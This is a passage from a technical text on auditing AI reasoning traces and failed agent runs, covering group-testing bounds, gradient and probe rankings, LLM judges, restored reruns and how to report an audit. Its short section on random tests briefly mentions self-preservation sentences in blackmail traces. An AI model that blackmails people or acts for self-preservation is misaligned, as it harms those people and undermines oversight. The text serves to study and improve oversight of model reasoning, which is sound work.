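The group testing designs described earlier treat every step as equally likely to be important. Suppose the auditor instead gives each step i its own probability pᵢ and treats the steps as independent. Aldridge and colleagues give the bound that then replaces the counting bound. A reliable search needs at least

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h(p_i)$$

tests, where h is the entropy function used earlier for noisy tests. It equals 1 for a step that is as likely as not to matter, and 0 for a step the auditor is already sure about. Li, Chan and colleagues (2014), in *Group Testing with Prior Statistics*, show that accepting an error probability of P lowers the bound only to (1 − P)H.

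Pools should still test positive about half the time, so likely steps belong in small pools and unlikely steps in large ones. Doger and Ulukus (2021), in *Group Testing with Non-identical Infection Probabilities*, turn this into a simple rule. The auditor adds steps to a pool S, likeliest first, and stops as soon as the chance that the pool contains no important step is one half or less:

$$\prod_{i \in S} (1 - p_i) \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

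If the pool tests positive, the auditor repeatedly splits it to find one important step, then returns any unsettled steps to the rest. An earlier method added up the probabilities instead and stopped when the sum was near one half. But the sum is the expected number of important steps, and a positive result shows only that the pool contains at least one. For example, two steps at 25% each add up to one half, but their pool tests positive only 44% of the time.

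The table uses the 16-step trace from the section on group testing, in which steps 6 and 11 are important, to show how useful guesses are. In each row, the auditor expects two important steps and follows Doger and Ulukus's rule.

| The auditor's guesses | Lower bound on the average | Tests for this trace |
|---|---|---|
| Every step 1 in 8 | 8.7 | 9 |
| Steps 2, 6, 11 and 14 at 40%, the rest 1 in 30 | 6.4 | 6 |
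| Steps 2, 4, 9 and 14 at 40%, the rest 1 in 30 | 6.4 | 11 |

With the good guesses, the auditor tests steps 2 and 6 together (positive), then step 2 alone (negative), so step 6 must be the important one. Steps 11 and 14 together are positive, and so is step 11 alone. Tests of two large pools then rule out all the other steps. With the bad guesses, the first two pools are negative, and finding steps 6 and 11 among the other 12 steps takes nine more tests.

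The bad guesses cost only two tests more than having no guesses at all. Doger and Ulukus prove that finding an important step takes fewer than

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} + 2$$

tests, counting from the first positive test of its pool, where p is the step's guessed probability. Halving the guess therefore raises the limit by only one test. The limit is six tests for a guess of 1 in 30 and 11 for a guess of 1 in 1,000.

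Extreme confidence is more dangerous, because the algorithms that Li, Chan and colleagues describe rule out a step without testing it if its estimated probability of mattering is below P/(2n), where P is the permitted error rate and n is the number of steps. For 16 steps and an error rate of 5%, that threshold is 1 in 640. If the auditor with the bad guesses had rated the unmarked steps below it, the search would have stopped once the four marked steps tested negative and reported that no step mattered.

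### Ranking steps by gradients

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important*, the removal study by Nikankin and colleagues, compares several ways of guessing which steps matter. It covers five reasoning models on MATH-500 and HARP, a set of 4,780 competition problems. The researchers first cut each trace to the shortest opening that leads the model to the correct answer. These openings contain 34% to 64% of the steps on average. The researchers then search each opening for a core set of steps. As in delta debugging, the search ends when removing any single remaining step would make the set fail.

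They guide the search with gradients, which show how much a small change to one part of the input would change the network's output. The influence of step i on a later step j is

$$I(s_i, s_j) = \left\| \frac{\partial \sum_{t \in s_j} P_t}{\partial E_{s_i}} \right\|,$$

where P_t is the model's probability for each token t in step j, and E is the list of numbers that represents step i at the network's input. This takes one backward pass through the network for each later step, and the model writes no text. The auditor does need access to the model's weights.

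The search first works backwards from the last step of the opening, adding the steps that account for most of the influence on each step already included. It tries ten settings for how much influence to include and keeps the smallest that still gives the correct answer. Then it removes the remaining steps one at a time, least influential first, and puts a step back if the answer is lost or the text becomes too unnatural.

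For comparison, Nikankin and colleagues removed steps in random order and in an order Gemini 2.5 Pro chose after reading them. The table gives the range of average sizes across the ten pairs of model and problem set.

| How the search chose what to remove | Core set as a share of the opening |
|---|---|
| Gradients | 18% to 31% |
| Random order | 22% to 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% to 43% |

Random order is a strong baseline. Gradients gave a smaller core set than random order in nine of the ten pairs, all except Olmo 3 on HARP, but the average difference was only about 2.5 percentage points. Using Gemini's judgments of which steps were dispensable did worse than random order in all ten pairs, with core sets about 10 points larger on average.

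The study doesn't report the number of tests, which would matter more to an auditor than a few points of size. But its first stage works like a series of pooled tests, since each setting removes many steps at once. This stage cleared between 24% and 39% of the opening on average, in at most ten tests. The random version lacks this stage and took much longer to run, so gradients probably help more with speed than with the final result.

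### Probes on the model's activations

Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether a model's internal activity shows which steps are important. They trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the activations at one step and predicts whether the step is removable. The training labels came from the gradient-guided search. They labeled steps cleared in the first stage as removable and steps in the core set as important, and left out the steps in between.

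The probes were right 80% to 84% of the time on sets with equal numbers of both kinds, where guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at most 60%, even when given the whole trace. The probes' accuracy fell to between 57% and 76% when the probed model saw only the step, without the question or earlier reasoning. The probes therefore rely partly on how a step relates to what came before it. They can't use later steps, because the activations can't reflect text the model hasn't written yet.

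Since gradients are computed from activations, the probe might only have learned to reproduce the gradient ranking. To check, the researchers trained new probes on labels from the random-order search. These still scored 75% to 83%, compared with 50% for probes trained on random labels. Probes also worked about as well when a different model processed the trace, so an auditor might be able to use an open model's activations to study a closed model's reasoning.

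The gap between the probes and the judge is partly due to how Nikankin and colleagues set up the comparison. They trained the probes on thousands of labelled steps but gave Gemini no labelled examples. They also told Gemini that a step was removable if all later sentences remained logically supported without it, whereas the labels depend only on whether the model still reaches the answer, which it can often do by filling the logical gap itself. The probe scores may also be somewhat high, because the researchers report the best result from any point in training and exclude the intermediate steps, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

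Even a signal with 80% accuracy saves fewer tests than it might seem. Suppose a trace has 144 steps, five of them important, and the signal is equally accurate on important and unimportant steps. It would flag four of the five important steps but also about 28 of the other 139.

| Signal | Chance that a flagged step is important | Chance that an unflagged step is important | Lower bound on tests |
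|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.3 |
| 60% accurate | 5.1% | 2.3% | 30.8 |
| 80% accurate | 12.6% | 0.9% | 25.6 |

The more accurate signal lowers the bound by about six tests, and the less accurate one by about half a test. A graded score could save more tests than a yes-or-no flag. But the probe predicts whether a step belongs to one particular core set, so it may give a low score to a step in a different sufficient set.

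Nikankin and colleagues also report a negative result that affects how an auditor should follow up a guess. They changed one step at a time in four ways:

- They deleted the step.
- They replaced it with filler of the same length.
- They had another model paraphrase it.
- They replaced its activations with an average of its activations in ten unrelated traces.

In the vast majority of cases, none of these affected whether the model reached the correct answer. They caused small disturbances inside the model, but the sizes of those disturbances couldn't be used to sort the steps into useful types. An auditor who tests only the top-ranked step will therefore usually get a negative result, even if the ranking is good. It makes more sense to delete several high-ranked steps together, or to keep them and delete the rest.

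### What a judge can tell from the text

*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, by Du and colleagues, addresses the same question for consequential steps. A step is consequential if rollouts show that it changes the chance of reaching the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers gave four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked them to judge how much that step had changed this chance.

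Du and colleagues measured how well judges ranked the consequential steps near the top, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when fewer unimportant steps come before the consequential ones. A random ranking would score about 0.02, because about 2% of the steps were consequential. The practical maximum was about 0.6 instead of 1, because the rollouts behind the labels are noisy. The best judge scored 0.065. Larger judges did better, but only when asked directly for the change a step caused. Estimating the chance before and after each step and subtracting was no better than random at any judge size.

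Training the same four models on rollout results from other traces helped, mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. The trained critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those traces, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a correct answer.

If an auditor tests the five steps that a trained critic ranks highest among 1,000 steps from traces with wrong answers, about three will be consequential. For 1,000 steps from traces with correct answers, the expected number is fewer than one. That is still several times better than choosing at random, but about 20 of those 1,000 steps are consequential, so testing the top five misses nearly all of them.

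Some of the critics' success on wrong answers may come from recognising the step that states the final answer, which doesn't require understanding the error. That step is often consequential in these traces because the model commits to a wrong answer at the very end. The critics also did worse on long traces from a model with its thinking mode on, where only about 0.5% of steps were consequential. They scored 0.037 to 0.066, against a practical maximum of about 0.3.

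Neither study used one of the strongest current models as its judge, so a stronger judge might find more of the important steps. But the trained critics improved little with size, which suggests that some of the missing information isn't in the text. Du and colleagues point out that importance, as they define it, is a property of the model's behaviour. Whether a step changed the outcome depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the trace doesn't show.

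### Reading long agent runs

With agent runs, text is often the only signal available, because rerunning an agent takes a lot of compute and is sometimes impossible. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that tries not to trust the agent's account uncritically. Before reading the run, a language model uses the task, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final output to write down what a proper solution should involve. *FALAT* leaves the intermediate steps out of this stage because an early mistake can make every later step look reasonable.

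The model then does the following:

1. It summarises the run in sections and lists steps that depart from the expectation or contradict themselves.
2. It labels how each suspect step relates to later ones, for example as building on an error, introducing a new one or correcting one. It drops suspects whose effects never reach the final output.
3. It keeps the three strongest suspects and considers whether correcting each would have saved the run.
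4. It compares the winner with the two steps on either side, arguing for and against each.

Rafi and colleagues tested FALAT on Who&When, the benchmark of 184 failed agent runs described earlier. They compared it with CHIEF, an older method that traces errors back through a causal graph, and ran both methods with the same three language models. The table gives each method's best result.

| Method | Correct step, automatically built systems | Correct step, hand-built systems |
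|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 37.3% | 17.0% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |

With its best model, FALAT found the right step in about 40% of all 184 runs, below the 49% to 53% that Deng and colleagues reached with newer models. Skipping the step of writing the expectation first cut accuracy from 42.0% to 36.5% on the automatically built systems but made no difference on the hand-built ones. Every check relies on a model's judgment, including whether a correction would have saved the run, so FALAT's output is a set of candidate steps to test by intervention.

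A near miss can still guide testing. On the hand-built systems, FALAT's best model came within five steps of the right step 53% of the time. Suppose a run has 130 steps and one decisive error. Ordinary halving takes up to eight tests. If the auditor first checks the 11 steps around FALAT's suspect in one test, the whole search takes up to five tests when the error is among them and up to eight when it isn't. At the 53% rate, those maximums average about 6.4. FALAT would probably be less accurate on a run that long, which would reduce the saving.

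*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies runs too long for a judge to read in full. The researchers collected 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens. People had identified the kind of error that first derailed each one. A judge searching such a long log tends to settle early on a plausible explanation, so the researchers prompted it three more times to challenge its diagnosis and look for evidence it hadn't read. As a control, they only asked it to reconsider.

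With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, searching for new evidence raised the F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608, while reconsidering raised it only to 0.479. With GPT-5.5, both methods raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569, so the instruction to look for new evidence gave no further improvement. On TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 runs with a median of 100,000 tokens, searching beat reconsidering for both judges. Searching raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.482 to 0.543 and the average cost per run from $1.59 to $3.43. Taking a majority vote among four separate diagnoses cost $6.52 per run and lowered the score to 0.430.

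Finding the exact location of an error remained difficult. Opus 4.8 located the earliest harmful passage in three of 33 research runs at first, and in five after searching. More prompting made results worse on short runs. On the automatically built Who&When runs, which have a median length of 2,400 tokens, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 to 0.437. Raj and colleagues suggest that the judge had already read nearly everything, so the prompts only pushed it to abandon correct answers.

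### Why some tests should be random

A signal that comes from the text can mislead an auditor in the same way the text can. An auditor who chooses steps by their wording may never test one that looks innocent, like the turning point of the base-16 trace. A judge would probably also use tests on the self-preservation sentences in the blackmail traces, which turned out to matter very little.

Testing only the top-ranked steps doesn't reveal this problem. If three of the top five turn out to be important, the ranking looks successful, but important steps lower down could still have been missed. Gradients and probes don't depend on how a step looks to a reader, but they can also rank steps badly. Nikankin and colleagues tested theirs only on mathematics, so a probe trained on those labels could do so in a trace about blackmail or hiring.

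One remedy is to mix each guess with a uniform one. In the 144-step trace with five important steps, the auditor could use

$$p_i' = 0.9\,p_i + 0.1 \times \frac{5}{144}.$$

No step's probability can then fall below about 1 in 288. By Doger and Ulukus's limit, finding an important step takes at most ten tests from the first positive test of its pool, however wrong the signal was about it. If the signal was right about a step, the mixing raises that step's limit by at most 0.15 tests. At least when pools follow the standard rule, mixing therefore protects against a confident mistake with few extra tests.

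The auditor can also set aside some of the tests, perhaps a tenth, for steps chosen at random rather than by the signal. The correction that Meng and colleagues use in training relies on the same idea, because it is right on average only if every decision has some chance of being tested. Some of these random tests should remove several steps together, because removing a low-ranked step alone would give a negative result if another step in the trace can substitute for it.

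## Checking that the search found the right steps

Suppose an adaptive search of a 144-step trace labels five steps important and the other 139 unimportant. The quickest check is to delete all 139 together and force the model to answer. If it gives the original answer, the five remaining steps are sufficient.

*Strict Group Testing and the Set Basis Problem*, by Damaschke, Sheikh Muhammad and Wiener, studies searches that must include this kind of check. Hwang's method assumes that there are at most k defective items and stops once it has found k. In strict group testing, the searcher must also show that there are no others, so every cleared item must appear in at least one negative pool. This adds few tests. Finding one defective item among 144 takes up to eight tests if the searcher knows that there is exactly one, and up to nine if the searcher has to confirm that there are no others.

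In a trace, though, a negative pool doesn't always rule out the steps in it. If a search of the ten-step trace returns steps 4 to 6, the check passes because the model can answer from the remaining text, but the model may have relied on steps 1 to 3 in the original run.

Three further checks cover some of what joint removal leaves open:

- Delete each listed step alone from the full trace. If the answer survives, something else can replace that step, as step 50 replaces step 100 in the 128-step trace.
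- Keep the listed steps and delete a random half of the cleared ones, several times over. Joint removal hides a correction because it deletes the error too, but a random half contains a given correction without its error a quarter of the time. If nothing else masks the effect, 11 such tests have a 96% chance of exposing it.
- Delete the whole trace. If the model still gives the same answer, almost any set of steps will look sufficient.

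The last check matters most for easy questions. For one film review that Basu and Chakraborty tested, GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences of reasoning. Removing any one of them didn't change the answer, and any one alone was enough to produce it. A sentence picked at random would therefore pass the joint-removal check.

Random sets give a fairer comparison. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare an explanation with M random sets of the same size, and calculate

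$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{M + 1}.$$

If the auditor keeps 19 random sets of five steps and none preserves the answer as well as the five listed steps, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Without this comparison, the ordinary effect of damaging the text can look like evidence that the search found the right steps. For step-level reasoning, an older scoring method and the comparison with random sets disagreed in 44% of 120 combinations of model, task and measure. In 92% of those disagreements, only the older method gave a positive result. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on everyday questions, removing the chosen text scored 0.95 out of 1 but did more damage than random removals only 19% of the time.

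The result can also depend on the intervention. In a test on individual words, one model's explanations beat random ones 86% of the time when the researchers deleted the other words, but only 43% of the time when they swapped in words from other examples. Basu and Chakraborty therefore recommend reporting results from at least two interventions.

### What random spot checks can rule out

If a share r of all possible tests of some kind would be positive, the chance that m random ones are all negative is (1 − r)^m. Setting this to 5% gives

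$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

If m random tests find no positives, the auditor can be 95% confident that the positive rate is below about 3/m. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

Suppose the auditor deletes 60 of the 139 cleared steps, one at a time, and the answer never changes. By the rule of three, fewer than 5% of the cleared steps affect the answer, so the search missed at most six. An exact calculation lowers that limit to five because the auditor draws from a small group without repeats. If each test misses a real effect 10% of the time, the 5% limit rises to about 5.6%.

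This is a weak result for 60 tests, since testing every cleared step would take only 139. Spot checks make more sense across many audits. If three random checks in each of 100 traces all came back negative, that would put the average rate of missed steps below about 1%, though a few unusual traces could still have many.

The bound also applies only to the kind of test the auditor ran. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly warns that a count of zero means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly the researchers looked. Sixty single deletions put no bound on the number of pairs of steps that can substitute for each other. Testing random pairs doesn't help much. If 300 of the trace's 10,296 pairs all test negative, the positive rate is probably below 1%, but that still allows about 100 pairs. If there is only one such pair, 300 tests have a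 3% chance of finding it.

### Testing the search where the answer is known

An auditor can measure how often a search goes wrong by running it on cases where the important steps are already known. For a short trace, the auditor can identify those steps by testing every subset. Forcing five answers for each of the 1,024 subsets of a ten-step trace takes 5,120 short outputs and reveals every interaction under that intervention, but a twenty-step trace has more than a million subsets. Short traces are also where a search saves the fewest tests, and their steps may interact differently from those of a long trace.

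Another option is to build the dependencies into the problem, as in the logic puzzles that Nakamura used. Because the proofs are known, Nakamura could trace 36 of 39 links that the audit wrongly reported to random variation in the model's output, which occurred even with sampling turned off. Repeating the tests should therefore remove many of them. Bugs in the audit software can still distort the results. After Nakamura fixed two bugs and reran the study, the share of correctly solved puzzles with a step that ignored one of its premises rose from 28% to 66%.

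For agents, researchers can plant an error in a successful run. *ReCast* (2026) describes this method in Who&When Pro, whose builders insert one controlled error, let the run continue, and keep it only if it now fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known decisive step. These labels have better causal support than a reader's opinion, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Each run also has only one planted cause, so the benchmark can't test whether a search handles failures that need two mistakes.

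### Predicting the new answer in advance

A changed answer may mean only that the intervention disrupted the model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane address this by working out beforehand what the new answer should be. Their problems use made-up names and facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model has to follow a chain of two to six facts, stating each intermediate name. To test one step, they do the following:

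1. Change one fact so that the step would give a different name, and run the model on the changed prompt.
2. Record the network's activations where the model writes that name.
3. Rerun the original prompt, put the recorded activations in place of those for the original name, and let the model finish.
4. Count the step as used only if the model gives the specific answer that follows from the new name.

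They call this a flip to the target. They also ran the standard text-editing test on the same problems. In this test, they replaced the name in the written step, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with the activation changes made at layer 8 of 36.

| Intervention | Answers that flip to the target |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations at the stated step | 76.9% |
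| Put the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Replace the activations at the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Replace the activations after the model has answered | 0% |
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |

On the same cases, text editing produced the target answer 11.4 percentage points more often than changing activations did. Only the text edit worked in 111 cases, and only the activation change worked in 14. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, falling from 20 points for chains of two facts to seven points for chains of six. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its stated steps less often, and the rate at which it used them fell from 68% on the shortest chains to 30% on the longest.

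Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its written steps, and that auditors should treat its results as upper bounds. But changing activations has limits too, which may explain some of the gap between the two methods. Even changing the activations for the original fact worked only 83% of the time, five points below the text-editing rate. A change at layer 8 also leaves the original name readable in earlier layers. The model's true rate of reliance on its written steps may therefore lie between the rates the two methods give, at least for small models on simple lookup problems.

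An auditor without access to activations can still predict the answer that an edit should produce. If one step's result is 48 and the next step doubles it, changing 48 to 50 should change the answer from 96 to 100. An answer of 100 is much better evidence that the model used the step than an answer of 7. Predicting the answer doesn't solve the answer-line problem that Garcia found, though, because a model that copies an edited answer line will also give the predicted answer.

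### Rerunning an agent from a restored state

Agent runs are harder to check because changing the text doesn't undo what the agent has done to its files or tools. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that only read the finished log. The researchers restarted two software agents from points along 107 failed runs and measured the chance of success from each point. At 66% of the steps that four leading models labelled as mistakes, the chance of success didn't drop. Only seven of 188 answers named the decisive step. The newest judges also reported mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs.

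Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a judge can't tell by reading whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They say anyone who blames an agent's history should restore the agent and its environment to a point partway through the run, change only the suspect part of the history, and let the agent continue. The change might correct an old error, attribute the same text to a different speaker, replace the history with harmless text of equal length, or insert a new error.

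Correcting only the record of a mistake isolates the effect of what the agent reads. If an agent deleted a file by mistake, correcting the record of the deletion doesn't bring the file back. To measure the mistake's total effect, the auditor has to restart from a point before the deletion, or restore the file as well as correct the record.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also surveyed current practice by having two language models classify 41 papers on why agents fail. One model counted 22 papers that changed an agent's history or surroundings partway through and let it continue, but only one that restored a working state. The other model counted 13 and three, respectively. These counts are a rough guide to the field, because the papers were a convenience sample and the models saw only the researchers' reading notes. Among the methods that rerun agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported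 how closely a restored run matches the original. These methods include Shah's Causal Agent Replay, which Shah validated only on artificial processes.

Their own experiment shows how a restored run can differ from the original without anyone noticing. They saved 24 states from a test environment in which tools fail at random, restored each state five times, and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The saved data matched exactly, and the five copies of each state always matched one another. But the copies differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the current position in the random number sequence that determines which tools fail, so all five copies restarted from the same wrong position. Saving that position removed every difference.

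The final result never changed in this experiment because the script retried each failed tool. Checking only final results would therefore have missed the problem, and the experiment doesn't show how much the problem would affect a real agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing restored runs with the original before changing anything. An exact match may be impossible with a hosted model. They sent identical requests with the same random seed to one hosted model, and the text differed in all four comparisons. If an exact match is impossible, the auditor has to compare success rates over repeated runs.

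A reasoning trace without tools is easier to restore because the question and the text so far contain everything the model needs to continue. The auditor should still rerun the unaltered trace and check that it leads to the original answer at the expected rate.

### Repairing the step and rerunning

If a step caused a failure, correcting it should make the run succeed. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses this to confirm which step was at fault. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes up to three small corrections. The program applies each one, recomputes the later steps, and counts the step as responsible if any correction turns the failure into a success.

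| Task | Failed runs | Repaired | How the program checked the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 330 | 52% | A language model predicted the outcome |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 488 | 41% | It ran the code |
| SealQA Hard, web research | 146 | 22% | A language model predicted the outcome |
| MedBrowseComp, medical research | 335 | 44% | A language model predicted the outcome |

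In total, the program repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%. Only the MBPP repairs were checked by running code, and the MBPP counts are uncertain because the published passes and failures add up to more than the number of problems. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two research tasks and confirmed 91% and 86% of those they could judge.

The model that proposes corrections also sees the right answer but is told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of successful corrections fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and six on MedBrowseComp. It barely changed on GSM8K and rose by six points on MBPP. Some corrections on the web research task may therefore have worked because they introduced the answer.

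A successful repair also doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure. A correction at step 8 can make up for an error at step 3. A repair can also succeed by chance, because the program tries many. With ten steps and three corrections for each, 45% of runs would be repaired even if each attempt had only a 2% chance of success. The auditor can measure how often chance repairs a run by rerunning from the same steps equally often without any correction. Bonagiri and colleagues instead compared their method with two that rewrite the whole answer. On MBPP, one of these fixed 80% of failures without locating a faulty step.

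### What an audit report should state

The table shows how an auditor might report the search that returned five of 144 steps.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | These five steps are enough for the model to give its original answer when it has to answer at once. |
| Intervention | Deleted steps and forced an answer, after removing every sentence that states the answer. |
| Threshold | The answer counts as changed if its share falls from 90% to 75% or lower. |
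| Rollouts | 150 forced answers per test, and 150 on the unaltered trace. |
| Pools tested in the search | 32, with the members and result of each. |
| Checks | Deleted all 139 cleared steps together, each listed step alone, 11 random halves of the cleared steps, and the whole trace. Kept 19 random sets of five steps. |
| Interactions ruled out | No listed step has a substitute. A correction among the cleared steps would probably have shown up. |
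| Not tested | Whether the model would recover if it could keep reasoning, and whether replacing steps gives the same result as deleting them. |

The checks take 37 tests, more than the search, but the search and checks together take 69, less than half of the 144 needed to test every step once. If deleting one of the listed steps alone had left the answer unchanged, the auditor would have to report that the step has a substitute, and either search for the substitute or list it as unknown.
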